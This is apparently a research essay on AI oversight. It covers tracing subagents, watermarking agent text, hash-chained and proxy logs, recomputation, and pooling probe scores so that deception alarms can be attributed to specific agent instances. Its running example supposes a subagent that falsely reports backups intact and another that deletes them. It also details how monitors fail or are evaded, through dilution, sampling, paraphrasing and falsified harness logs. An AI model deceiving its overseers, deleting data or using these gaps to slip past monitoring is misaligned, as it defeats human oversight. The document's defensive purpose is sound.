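The span for a model request includes the request ID, the model's name, the number of tokens read from the cache, the session ID and, for subagents, an agent_id. It can also include a parent_agent_id, but Claude Code omits this for agents that the main session started directly. P's spans therefore have neither agent field, while F1's have only an agent_id. A monitor has to interpret an agent_id without a parent_agent_id as "a child of P".

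By default, spans leave out the text of prompts and commands. The trace would show that F2 ran a shell command, but not that the command deleted the backups, unless the operator had turned on OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS beforehand. An operator can also log whole request bodies, but Claude Code truncates them at 60 KB unless it saves them to separate files. At about four characters per token, 60 KB holds roughly the first 15,000 of P's 96,000 tokens, so the log would not include the malicious instruction at token 40,000.

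Claude Code sends the traceparent header with each model request when it connects directly to Anthropic's API. A company that uses its own proxy has to turn this on.

Tracing may also reveal when one agent launches another from the command line, as Fable 5.1 tried to do. Anthropic's *Observability with OpenTelemetry* explains that Claude Code passes the trace ID to every shell command it runs. If the command starts a second copy of Claude Code in non-interactive mode, that copy puts its spans in the same trace. An interactive copy ignores the ID. The second copy doesn't inherit the address for sending telemetry, so the company needs to set it in the managed settings that apply to all users. Even then, if the launch command cleared the variable that holds the trace ID, the second copy's spans would be left out of the trace.

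The chain of identities can also end before it reaches the principal. If a company serves many customers from one deployment, the identity attributes show the company's own credential, so Anthropic advises adding each end user's ID to the telemetry.

### Work that doesn't fit a tree

P starts F1 in the background, so the tool call returns immediately. The call's span may last a fraction of a second while F1 works under it for an hour. A monitor that closes the trace when the root span ends would miss most of that work. M is even harder to nest under a parent span, because it starts at the end of a turn, when that span is finishing.

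In Claude Code, a trace normally covers one prompt, so a run with several prompts has several traces. If the engineer types a new prompt while F1 is working, F1 may write its report in one trace and P may read it in the next. The two traces share a session ID unless the engineer uses the `/clear` command, which assigns a new one. Resuming a session usually starts a new trace too, because the next prompt opens a new root span. But if a hook had postponed a tool call, that call's spans join the earlier trace when the session resumes.

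A tree also allows each span only one parent, as Datadog notes. When P summarises the work for the engineer, the summary depends on reports from both F1 and F2. In Claude Code's tree, the model call that writes the summary has the engineer's prompt as its parent, so the tree shows neither dependency.

Span links can record these relationships. OpenTelemetry defines a link as a causal connection from one span to another, in the same trace or a different one, and a span can have any number of links. Its guide recommends them when one operation queues work that another carries out later, at an unpredictable time.

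A harness could record the call that started a span's work as its parent and the sources of its input as links. F1 would have P's tool call as its parent. P's summary would have P's current turn as its parent and links to the final spans of F1 and F2. M would start its own trace, with links to P's last turn and to F1's report. If F2 resumed the next day, its new span would link to its last span from the day before. The harness has to create these links because a general tracing library has no information about which earlier outputs are in a prompt.

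### A record that joins a flag to a trace

To connect a flag with an agent, the operator needs one record per request that combines information from the server, the probe and the harness. The following example has ten fields. Three are the same for every agent in the run: the model version (weights w5, no adapter), the probe version (p3) and the layer (40). The other seven differ:

| Field | P | F1 | F2 | M |
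|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | r10 | r11 | r12 | r13 |
| Flagged token range | None | None | None | 96,870 |
| Cached length | 96,640 | 97,600 | 98,400 | 96,800 |
| Instance | s71, main | s71, a01 | s71, a02 | s71, a03 |
| Parent | None | P | P | P, through the harness |
| Fork position | None | 96,000 | 96,000 | 96,950 |
| Trace | t1 | t1 | t1 | t2, linked to t1 |

Here F1's report has reached P's conversation at positions 96,800 to 96,949. M copies the conversation and processes the report before P does, and the probe fires at the word "intact". F1's own tokens had scored just below the threshold. The overseer can now run the join:

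1. The flag has request ID r13. The matching span belongs to instance a03, so M made the request.
2. The flagged position, 96,870, is past the cached length of 96,800. M's request therefore computed this activation itself.
3. The position is before M's fork position of 96,950. M inherited the text and didn't write it.
4. M's trace links to t1, which contains P's conversation. The overseer converts its messages back into tokens and finds that position 96,870 is in the report from F1.
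5. The same trace contains F2's tool calls, including the command that deleted the backups.

Removing any field leaves a question open:

| Missing field | Question the overseer can no longer answer |
|---|---|
| Request | Which call produced the flag? |
| Model version | Which weights and adapter would reproduce the activation? |
| Probe version | Can this score be compared with last month's? |
| Layer | Which activation should a replay check? |
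| Token range | Which words set off the probe? |
| Cached length | Did M compute the activation, or did the monitor retrieve an old one? |
| Instance | Which process should the company stop? |
| Parent | Who started M, and which other agents have the same parent? |
| Fork position | Did the flagged text come from M's own part of the conversation? |
| Trace | What were the other agents doing, and who deleted the backups? |

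If the fork position wasn't recorded, an overseer who has the prompts' token IDs can find it by checking where F1's prompt stops matching P's. The cached length of F1's first request gives a quicker estimate, but only if the whole prefix was still in the cache.

Retries can break the join at step 1. If a connection times out, the harness may never receive the server's request ID, even though the server has processed the prompt and the probe may have fired. Claude Code therefore creates its own ID for each attempt and sends it in a header. Its span lists the IDs for all attempts, so a server that logs the header can still match the probe's flag to the agent.

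### Sampling, clocks and retention

Many companies keep only a sample of their traces to save money. W3C describes keeping 1 in 100 at random. At that rate, a flagged trace has a 99% chance of being discarded. If a certain kind of deception raises five flags a year, each in a separate trace, the company has only a 4.9% chance of keeping at least one of them. It would need 299 flagged traces for a 95% chance. The overseer in the example needs both t1 and t2, and if the company samples them independently, the chance of keeping both is 1 in 10,000.

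The company can instead wait until the work is finished and then keep every flagged trace, which W3C lists as a delayed decision. But M's flag may come after the company has discarded t1. The safer option is to keep the joined record for every request and sample only the bulky text. At 200 bytes per record, the 357,161 model calls that Zhu and colleagues analysed would need about 71 MB.

Stopping an agent can also destroy evidence. Claude Code holds finished spans in memory and sends them every five seconds by default. If an overseer kills the process as soon as a flag arrives, any unsent spans are lost, possibly including the one for F2's deletion. The operator can shorten the interval to one second. A clean shutdown is also better than a kill, because Claude Code then tries to send the remaining spans.

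Differences between clocks can reverse the logged order of events. Suppose the server's clock is two seconds ahead of the harness's, and the probe fires on F2's plan one second before F2 deletes the backups. The logs will show the flag one second after the deletion, as though it came too late to prevent it.

The overseer can estimate the difference from any completed request. Let t₁ and t₂ be the times when the harness sends the request and receives the full reply, by its own clock. Let s₁ and s₂ be the times when the server receives the request and finishes the reply, by the server's clock. If the server's clock is ahead by θ, then

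s₂ − t₂ ≤ θ ≤ s₁ − t₁

because the server can't receive a request before the harness sends it or finish a reply after the harness has received it. If the harness records 10.0 and 14.0 seconds and the server records 12.1 and 15.9, the server is between 1.9 and 2.1 seconds ahead.

Agents in one Claude Code process share a clock, and the harness numbers their events. The numbering restarts when a new process resumes the session, so Anthropic advises sorting events by time and using the numbers only to break ties.

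The join fails once any of its sources expires. If the company keeps flags for a year but traces for 30 days, a two-month-old flag will have a request ID that nobody can match to an agent. Software updates can also break the join. Anthropic warns that the format of Claude Code's transcripts may change with any release, which would disrupt programs that match transcripts to telemetry.

### Finding the originating agent from logs

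A monitor can also raise alarms using only logs, without any activations. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that records when an application and each of its agents start and finish, along with every model call and tool use. For each agent's execution, the system measures things such as duration, token count and number of tools used, and it converts the text of each model output into a vector.

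The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The researchers trained one on the measurements and another on the text vectors, using over 2,000 normal runs of each application. A third combines the compressed forms from the other two. For an input X and its reconstruction X′, the system raises an alarm if

d(X′, X) > τ

where d is the mean squared error and τ is a threshold. A network that has seen only normal runs should reconstruct unusual ones poorly. After an alarm, one language model classifies the problem and another reads the log in order to name the first agent that introduced it.

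The main tests used seven scenarios with agents based on GPT-4o mini, which is far weaker than current models. Half of the runs in each test contained a failure. The combined detector gave these results, with the direct prompt injection row averaging three attacks:

| Failure | Accuracy | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| False instructions on a website | 94.1% | 6.0% |
| Direct prompt injection | 80.2% | 23.8% |
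| Hallucination | 76.5% | 11.6% |
| Bias | 66.4% | 32.6% |
| Poisoned memory | 47.7% | 65.4% |

The website attack sent agents to one deceptive link after another, which changed the pattern of events in the log. LogBERT, a conventional log-analysis method, did slightly better on this attack, with 95.9% accuracy, but was close to chance on hallucinations, at 50.6%. This partly supports the view of Wang and colleagues that conventional log analysis is inadequate for failures specific to agents. Poisoned memory is the closest case to a bad note from M. The combined detector did no better than chance on it, while the text detector alone reached 71.5%.

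On average, the combined detector raised an alarm on 26.7% of normal runs. If one run in a thousand contained a failure, the detector would raise about 267 false alarms per thousand runs. The classifying model reduced false alarms by about 60%, which would still leave more than a hundred. The detector's advantage is speed. It took 0.057 seconds on average, while the fastest language-model judges took more than eight seconds.

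The model that identifies the originating agent did better than those judges when the failure came from an attack, but slightly worse on hallucination and bias. It relies on the agents' names in the log, so if the harness logged F1 and F2 under P's identity, the model could only identify P. The detector also learns the normal behaviour of a particular application and may need retraining after a change such as a new tool. Normal behaviour would probably be harder to learn for a harness that starts a different number of forks for every task.

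### What the EU requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and allow providers and users to monitor the system. Other articles require both groups to keep the logs they control for at least six months, so a company covered by these rules couldn't rely on Claude Code's transcripts, which the software deletes after 30 days by default.

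The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves these dates to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. An ordinary coding job like the engineer's would usually not count as high-risk.

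Article 12 doesn't mention instances. It specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, where they must record details such as the time of each use, the database searched and the people who verified the result. A log that merged P, F1, F2 and M into one actor might therefore satisfy the wording, although a regulator could argue that it fails to identify the source of a risk.

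## Checking authorship when logs are missing or doubted

An overseer can use traces to match a flag to an agent only if the logs are available and trustworthy. If the engineer pastes F1's report into an email without a trace ID, a colleague may ask a month later which agent wrote that the backups were intact. The logs may also survive but come from a harness the overseer doubts. In either case, the overseer needs evidence from the text itself, from records that the harness can't change undetected, or from running the model again.

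### Watermarking each agent's text

*When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called Implicit Execution Tracing (IET). Each agent has a secret key that slightly changes which words it chooses. An auditor who holds all the keys can later work out which agent wrote each part of a text.

Before a model picks a token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. IET uses the agent's key and the preceding text to raise some logits a little and lower others. The pattern looks random to anyone without the key. It changes from token to token, so the agent doesn't overuse a few words.

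To read the watermark, the auditor takes each token j and each agent a and calculates x[j, a], the push that a's key would have given that token. If a wrote the text, these values are positive on average. Otherwise they average about zero. The detector smooths them over a window of 64 tokens:

f(t, a) = (x[t, a] + … + x[t+63, a]) / 64

The agent with the highest f is the likely author of that stretch. To find hand-offs, the detector looks for points where the gap between the highest and second-highest f shifts.

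The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B in teams of four to six agents, with 484 conversations for each arrangement. IET assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Two older watermarks, adapted to give each agent a key, were right for 74% to 84%. GPT-5 mini, which had only the text, was right for at most 32%. IET's errors probably cluster around hand-offs, where the window covers two agents' text.

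The watermark did not significantly reduce accuracy on arithmetic or school maths problems, but each test had only 100 problems, so a loss of several points could have gone unnoticed. Its effect on code is unknown. The watermark may also be weaker in code, because often only a few next tokens are plausible.

Nian and colleagues also changed the text after the agents had written it. In these tests the detector already had the true boundaries between agents:

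| Change to the text | Relative change in token accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cut to 75% of its length | −0.6% |
| Translated into French and back | −2.4% |
| Translated into Chinese and back | −5.3% |
| 10% of segments replaced with unwatermarked text | −5.6% |

Nobody in these tests tried to remove the watermark. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) warns that paraphrasing with a second model destroys watermarks of this general kind. Agents can do this unintentionally during ordinary work. If P rewrites F1's report for the engineer, the new text carries P's watermark. The detector would correctly identify P as the author of the words, even though the false claim came from F1.

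Watermarking text also helps little with F2, which deleted files and may have written almost no text. Some researchers watermark an agent's choice of actions instead, but *Is This Your Agent?* (2026) calls the reliability of such methods in changing contexts an open question.

### How much text a match needs

A simpler watermark than IET shows the statistics. This is an illustration, not a result from any of these papers. Suppose each key puts a random half of the vocabulary on a favoured list, which changes at every token. In n tokens of unrelated text, about n/2 will be on the list by chance. If the auditor finds g of them there, the test score is

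z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4).

If 68 of 100 tokens are on the list, z = (68 − 50) / 5 = 3.6. For a single key, the probability of a score this high by chance is 0.00016.

The more keys an auditor tries, the more likely a false match becomes. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), which analyzes user identification, corrects for this with 1 − (1 − p)^M, where p is the chance of a false match on one key and M is the number of keys. With 200 keys, the chance of at least one false match is about 3%. A harness that starts 20 subagents per job, each with its own key, would use 200 keys in ten jobs.

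The next table keeps the share of favoured tokens at 68% and varies the length:

| Tokens | z | False match, 4 keys | False match, 200 keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.8 | 14% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 2% | 66% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 0.06% | 3% |
| 200 | 5.1 | Below 0.001% | 0.004% |

Attributing a message therefore takes more text when the system has more agents. A sentence such as "the backups are intact" is far too short to attribute. Even incomplete logs help, because an auditor who knows which job produced the text has to try only four keys instead of 200.

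Fu and Russell (2025), in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, propose a partial remedy. They use some tokens for a common watermark, which shows that a watermarked model wrote the text, and the rest for the individual key. The auditor tests for the common watermark once, so adding users doesn't raise the false-alarm rate of that test.

When Nian and colleagues added unused keys, IET's accuracy fell only slightly, from 86.3% with four keys to 86.0% with twelve. But every passage came from one of the agents, so the detector only had to find the best-matching key. It would also match a paragraph the engineer typed to one of the keys, unless the operator added a minimum score.

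Each fork needs its own key. If F1 and F2 used P's key, the detector could attribute text only to P. Separate keys need not reduce cache reuse, because the watermark changes the logits, not the prompt. *KVMARK* (2026), which watermarks the caches that agents pass to each other, derives each key from a master secret and the agent's role. Two forks with the same role would get the same key, so an operator who borrowed this scheme should replace the role with the instance ID.

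### Hash-chained logs

If the logs exist but somebody may have altered them, a hash chain can reveal the change. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and even a small edit produces a different one. In the design that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, each log entry contains a hash of its own contents and of the entry before:

H[i] = hash(H[i−1], i, entry i)

vLLM identifies cache blocks in much the same way. If someone changes entry 50, its hash no longer matches, and recalculating it breaks the link to entry 51. An intruder with full access could recalculate the whole chain, so the operator has to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere the intruder can't reach.

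A secret key makes forgery harder still. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports 500 trials in which an attacker without the key edited, removed, reordered or forged entries in a keyed hash chain, and the check detected the tampering every time. None of the trials removed entries from the end, which leaves a shorter but valid chain. Comparing the chain with a saved copy of its latest hash would detect that too.

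Agents that work in parallel can each have their own hash chain. *KYA* (2026) keeps one per invocation. But if F2's entire chain disappeared, the chains of P, F1 and M would still pass verification. P's chain should therefore record the start of F2 and, when F2 finishes, the last hash of F2's chain.

A valid hash chain doesn't show that the log entries were true when the harness wrote them. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a coding harness falsify its own log in 28 runs. In half of them it left out the model's reply, and in the other half it added a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain passed verification every time. Logs can also be wrong without tampering. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left out tool calls the model had made.

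Dai and colleagues recommend keeping a second log, written outside the harness. A proxy records everything that passes between the harness and the model, and another program records which processes start and which files change. Comparing the harness's log with this second log exposed all 28 falsified logs. In a later test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms for added or changed text on 84 unaltered logs. It can still miss a change to a run's last tool output, because the harness never sends that output back to the model. The operator could also falsify the second log, but it would then differ from the model provider's own copies.

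Dai and colleagues audited 16 agent frameworks and found that none keeps a log an outsider can check without trusting the framework. A proxy log would be particularly useful for forks, because the recorded prompts would contain F1's instructions even if the harness labelled F1's requests as P's.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, separates integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the entries, from completeness, meaning that no entry is missing. Hash chains protect integrity. A system can improve completeness by refusing to run an action until its log entry is safely stored, as the system in *Bounded Agents* (2026) does. That would have recorded F2's deletion, provided F2 could not bypass the system.

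### Signed delegation

An agent that uses another service, such as a backup server, normally has to present a credential. IETF's *RFC 8693*, an internet standard, defines a way for the credential to name both the agent acting and the party it acts for. An authorization server issues the credential and usually signs it. A simplified version for F2 might contain:

```
{
  "sub": "engineer@company.example",
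  "act": {
    "sub": "F2",
    "act": { "sub": "P" }
  }
}
```

The top-level "sub" identifies the engineer, on whose behalf the agents work. The outer "act" identifies F2 as the current actor, and the "act" nested inside it identifies P as the previous actor. If F2 deletes the backups with this credential, the backup server can log all three names, which provides a record from outside the harness.

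The standard treats earlier actors as information only, so a server may use the engineer and F2, but not P, to decide what to allow. The nested names also have no signatures of their own. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* describes how an attacker with two genuine credentials could combine their steps into a chain of delegation that never happened. Since the signature covers the whole credential, the attacker would presumably have to get an authorization server to issue the false combination. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), still a draft, proposes rules for preserving and checking these chains.

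A signature shows which key was used, but not which instance generated the text. One harness may hold the credentials of every agent it runs, and if it gives F2's credential to F1 by mistake, the backup server will log F1's actions as F2's. F1 could also sign a paragraph it copied from M's notes.

Credentials are more reliable evidence of permission. In a worked example, Zhao considers an agent whose chat interface recorded that a user had confirmed an email. The company's policy required the authorization server to issue a permission for that recipient and attachment, but the server had issued none. The server's log therefore showed that the email broke the policy, even though the agent's own log suggested approval.

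### Verification by recomputation

An overseer with the logged tokens and a trusted copy of the model can repeat the computation. Repeating it is faster than the original generation because the model can process the prompt and the reply together in one prefill pass.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, compare the logged reply with what the model should have written. Models usually choose tokens with some randomness, which comes from a starting number called a seed. With the same seed, the verifier can reproduce the random number g[i] added for each possible token i. If ℓ[i] is that token's logit and T is the temperature, which controls how much randomness there is, the model picks the token with the highest

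s[i] = ℓ[i] + T · g[i].

The verifier calculates these values and subtracts the logged token's s from the highest s. The result is zero if the logged token is the one the verifier would have picked. In the tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the settings were correct.

The verifier can also compare activations. The server saves a compressed fingerprint of each activation, and the verifier computes its own and measures the distance between them. The table gives approximate amounts of text needed for reliable detection when at most 1% of correct batches may raise an alarm:

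| Fault | Tokens needed, text only | Tokens needed, activations |
|---|---|---|
| Weights reduced to 4 bits | 100 to 500 | 1 to 4 |
| KV cache reduced to 8 bits | 1,000 to 5,000 | 4 on Llama 3.1 8B, up to 20 on Qwen3-30B |
| Wrong seed | 100 to 500 | Can't detect |

Activations can't reveal a wrong seed because the model computes them before it chooses the next token. For the same reason, matching activations don't prove that the model wrote the text. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, a dishonest provider could write any text, run it through the model and save valid activation fingerprints.

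P, F1, F2 and M share the same weights, so confirming the model doesn't separate them, but checking their contexts can. *TOPLOC* (2025), an earlier fingerprinting method, detected every changed prompt in its tests. An overseer could therefore run the disputed report after F1's instructions and again after F2's, and see which fits. Giving each instance its own seed would provide a second check, unless the temperature is zero, when seeds make no difference. F1's report is 150 tokens long, near the lower end of the range for detecting a wrong seed. None of these studies tested either check on forks.

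Recomputation rarely reproduces the original numbers exactly. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 identical requests to a Qwen model produced 80 different replies, even though the model always took the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces such differences mainly to batch size, which affects rounding. Verifiers therefore usually allow a margin for harmless differences, but this margin can hide small faults. For example, Karvonen and colleagues' main text-only test couldn't reliably detect a temperature change from 1.0 to 1.1 on Qwen3-30B with mixed hardware.

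The margin may not be necessary. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reproduced results bit for bit on most of the models tested. The exceptions used certain low-precision code in which the order of additions varies from run to run. The operator has to record the GPU type, the exact weights, how the model is split across GPUs, the software versions and the batch size at each step. If a step mixes prefill and decode, the record also needs each request's stage and length. A monitor that maps tensor rows to requests already has most of the batch information, so the operator only needs to save it.

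Even an honest log would fail an exact match if the server had loaded cached state from another configuration.

Auditors can check a random sample instead of every record. If a fraction q of records is false, k checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. For q = 0.1%, Cankaya calculates that 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of finding one. Sampling can detect widespread falsification, but it's a poor way to find a single forged report from F1.

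### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What the overseer has to trust | What it identifies | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Whoever applies and stores the keys | The key behind a stretch of text | Short text, rewriting, shared keys |
| Hash-chained log | The harness when it wrote the entries, and a saved copy of the latest hash | Later changes to the log | Entries that were false or missing from the start |
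| Second log outside the harness | Whoever runs the proxy | Differences between the harness's log and the actual traffic | Traffic that avoids the proxy, or an operator who falsifies the second log |
| Signed delegation | The authorization server, and whoever holds the credentials | The credential used and the party it acts for | Shared credentials, spliced chains |
| Recomputation | The logged prompt and settings, and the verifier's copy of the model | The model, context and seed that fit the text | Missing prompts, or no access to the weights |

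A company that rents a closed model such as Claude can't watermark its agents or repeat their computations without the provider's help. It can set up a proxy log and issue separate credentials itself, so those are the best places to start. The proxy log matters more for F1, because F1's false report involved no credential.

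## How pooling scores hides or multiplies alarms

An overseer can check who wrote a suspicious passage only if a monitor has raised an alarm about it. A probe scores every token separately, so the monitor needs a rule for turning thousands of scores into one decision. Some rules hide a few suspicious tokens in a long conversation, while others raise more false alarms as conversations get longer or runs get larger.

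### Five ways to combine token scores

Combining token scores into one is called pooling. If s[t] is the score of token t in a text of n tokens, the common rules are:

- Mean: (s[1] + … + s[n]) / n
- Last token: s[n]
- Softmax attention: Σ exp(a[t]) · s[t] / Σ exp(a[t]), where a[t] is the relevance the probe gives to token t
- Maximum: the highest s[t]
- Maximum of rolling means: the highest value of (s[t−w+1] + … + s[t]) / w, for a window of w tokens

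Suppose 50 consecutive tokens in the middle of F1's instructions score 0.9, and all the other tokens score 0.05. Suppose also that the attention probe gives each suspicious token 100 times the weight of an ordinary one.

| Pooling rule | F1's whole prompt (96,400 tokens) | F1's own 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.050 | 0.156 |
| Last token | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Softmax attention | 0.09 | 0.84 |
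| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Maximum of 50-token means | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the mean misses the passage in both cases. Over the whole prompt, the mean is almost the same as the score of an ordinary token. This weakening of a real signal by many ordinary tokens is called dilution.

Attention reduces dilution only up to a point. Each of the 96,350 ordinary tokens gets little weight, but their combined weight is large. For the suspicious passage to get half the total weight, each of its tokens would need 1,927 times the weight of an ordinary one. If the pooling covered only F1's own 400 tokens, each would need only seven times the weight.

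Harmless tokens can't dilute the maximum score, but each one adds another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, the maximum would raise a false alarm on 9.2% of texts as long as F1's whole prompt, compared with 0.04% of texts as long as its instructions. Rolling means reduce this problem. If one token of the spy novel scores 0.97 and its neighbours score 0.05, the maximum is 0.97 but the highest 50-token mean is 0.07.

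The window has to suit the length of the signal, though. If F1's claim that the backups are intact takes up five tokens that each score 0.9, a 50-token window gives 0.14 and a 10-token window gives 0.48.

The operator also has to decide which tokens to pool. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) removed the chat template's formatting tokens from their data on high-stakes situations, because these made up 53% of the tokens in a training example and diluted the signal. For deception, they pooled only the assistant's reply, which in one example was 7 of 56 tokens. A monitor of forks could pool only the tokens each fork generated, though it would then miss a malicious instruction the fork had read.

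### One harmful request in a very long prompt

Kramár and colleagues' Gemini probes show how much dilution matters in practice. They trained most of the probes on 3,175 examples, none with very long prompts, and chose thresholds on short prompts. They then hid requests for help with cyberattacks among whole code repositories, placing each request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

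| Probe | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on harmless long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Softmax attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, maximum of rolling means | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Softmax attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |

In these results, the attention probe raised no false alarms on the long prompts and missed nearly nine in ten attacks. This is the opposite of the "overtriggering" on long contexts that the paper attributes to attention probes.

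An attention probe usually has several heads, each with its own way of weighting and scoring tokens, and adds up their weighted averages. MultiMax replaces each average with the highest value that any token reaches under that head:

score = max v[1, t] + max v[2, t] + … + max v[H, t]

Here v[h, t] is the value that head h gives to token t, H is the number of heads, and each maximum is taken over all tokens. Because each head counts only the most suspicious-looking token in the whole prompt, harmless code can't dilute the score but can raise it. That probably explains the many false alarms, although MultiMax results also varied widely with the random starting point of training.

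MultiMax also makes attribution harder. Each head can pick a different token, so F1's score could combine a peak from P's old conversation with another from F1's instructions. To see this, an overseer would need the position of the token that each head picked.

For further experiments, Kramár and colleagues chose the probe that uses rolling means. It computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest. Tokens outside a window don't affect its average, and one odd token usually has less effect than it would if the probe took the maximum over individual token scores. Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

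The error rates also depend on how the operator weighs false alarms against missed attacks. In the main results, the researchers gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack. When they gave it fifty times the weight, the selected probe's false alarm rate on long prompts fell to 0.37%, but it missed 9.96% of the attacks, and the attention probe missed 92.21%.

These probes read only users' prompts, and the researchers did not test whether a probe could raise an alarm partway through an agent's work. The probes' target was also a complete harmful request, and a five-token false claim in F1's report could be harder to find.

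### When the last token works better

On shorter texts, max pooling can do worse than reading only the last token. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe for rule violations in 20 regulatory domains, using the small model Llama-3.2-1B. The probe's average AUROC was 0.952 with the last token, 0.885 with max pooling and 0.853 with the mean over all tokens.

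This is compatible with the Gemini results because the texts were very different. Texts in the compliance test were at most 512 tokens long and ended with the case that the probe had to judge. By the last token, the model had just read the relevant facts, and attention could combine them in one activation. In the Gemini test, the request could be hundreds of thousands of tokens from the end. The Gemini study's main comparison did not include a last-token probe, and the compliance study did not include long texts.

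The compliance probe's performance depended heavily on the order of the text. When Sadhu and colleagues put the rule after the case, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.668. Adding one compliant-sounding sentence at the end made the probe miss 72.4% of the violations it had caught. A contrary sentence at the beginning had almost no effect.

Relying on the last token is a serious weakness when monitoring agents, because harnesses often control how a prompt ends. For example, a fork's first prompt in Qwen Code ends with the harness's message "Begin.", so a last-token probe reads an activation at or just after that word. That activation may still contain information about the fork's instructions, but the probe can use only what the model has carried forward to that position.

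Dilution can also occur inside the model. *LongGuard* (2026) measured how safety classifiers distribute attention from the final token of the input. As the harmless text grew, the share of attention on an unsafe passage fell. When the researchers repeated the unsafe passage to remove the dilution, its share was larger at 32,000 tokens than at 250, so length alone didn't cause the drop. A last-token probe may have the same weakness even though it doesn't average across tokens.

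Other comparisons also found no single best rule. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token worked best for detecting environmental topics, while the maximum worked best for social and governance topics. That study pooled activations before scoring them, taking the largest value along each direction separately. The resulting vector can mix values from several tokens, so there may be no single token to investigate. Bajwa and Poesio likewise found that the best rule depended on the behaviour and the data.

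For a long-running agent, I would use short rolling windows and save the position of the highest-scoring one. If the conversation includes a cached prefix, the monitor can continue from saved scores.

### One false alarm in many agents

Similarly, averaging scores across many instances can hide a single bad agent. If one subagent scores 0.9 and 199 others score 0.05, the average is 0.054. Raising an alarm when any instance crosses the threshold avoids this dilution, but each additional instance is another chance for a false alarm. Combining weak signals to detect agents working together is a different problem.

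Suppose each honest instance has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. For 200 independent subagents, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^200 = 18%.

Forks inherit the same text, so they aren't independent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives bounds on the chance of at least one false alarm that hold however the alarms are related. If each of n opportunities has a false-alarm rate of p, that chance is at least p and at most np, capped at 1. For 200 instances, each with a rate of 0.1%, the chance is between 0.1% and 20%.

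The lower bound applies when all the alarms have the same cause. The next table compares independent subagents with forks. In the last row, each fork has a 0.08% chance of a false alarm from the shared prefix and a 0.02% chance from its own tokens.

| Source of false alarms | Runs with at least one | What the overseer usually sees |
|---|---|---|
| Each instance's own text | 18% | One alarm |
| The shared prefix | 0.1% | 200 alarms at once |
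| Both | 4.0% | Usually one alarm, occasionally 200 |

Every row averages about one false alarm per five runs, but 200 simultaneous alarms may all come from the same line of a spy novel.

The monitor can use the block IDs that link flags to shared text to merge these alarms. It shouldn't merge alarms on matching words alone. If F1 and F2 independently write that the backups are intact, two agents have made the claim. It also shouldn't merge alarms by session or time, because a rule such as "one alarm per session every ten minutes" could discard a real alarm about F2 along with the copies of a false one.

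Block IDs won't link a flag raised when F1 writes a sentence to one raised when P reads it, because the preceding text differs, so linking them requires the trace. Gao tested repeated attempts at the same task, not forks with a common prefix, so we don't yet know how well deduplication works in practice.

Merging also doesn't change the share of runs that raise at least one alarm. To lower that, the operator has to change the threshold.

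### Thresholds for instances and runs

To keep false alarms to at most 1% of runs with 200 independent instances, an operator would need a false alarm rate of at most about 0.005% per instance, or one in 20,000. A threshold that strict would probably miss more real deception. It would also be stricter than necessary for forks, and the right threshold would change with the number of agents the harness started.

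A simpler way is to set the threshold using whole runs. The operator collects honest runs, records the highest score any instance reached in each, and chooses a threshold that few of these maximums exceed. This automatically accounts for shared prefixes. The honest runs should have about as many agents as the runs to be monitored, because the maximum tends to be higher with 200 agents than with four.

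How many honest runs does this take? Gao gives the minimum number m of independent honest cases for a false-alarm limit α, with at most a probability δ that the chosen threshold exceeds the limit:

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

With δ at 5%, a 5% limit requires 59 independent cases, a 1% limit requires 299 and a 0.1% limit requires 2,995. Fifteen runs with 200 forks each provide 3,000 scores but only 15 independent cases, which isn't enough even for a 10% limit.

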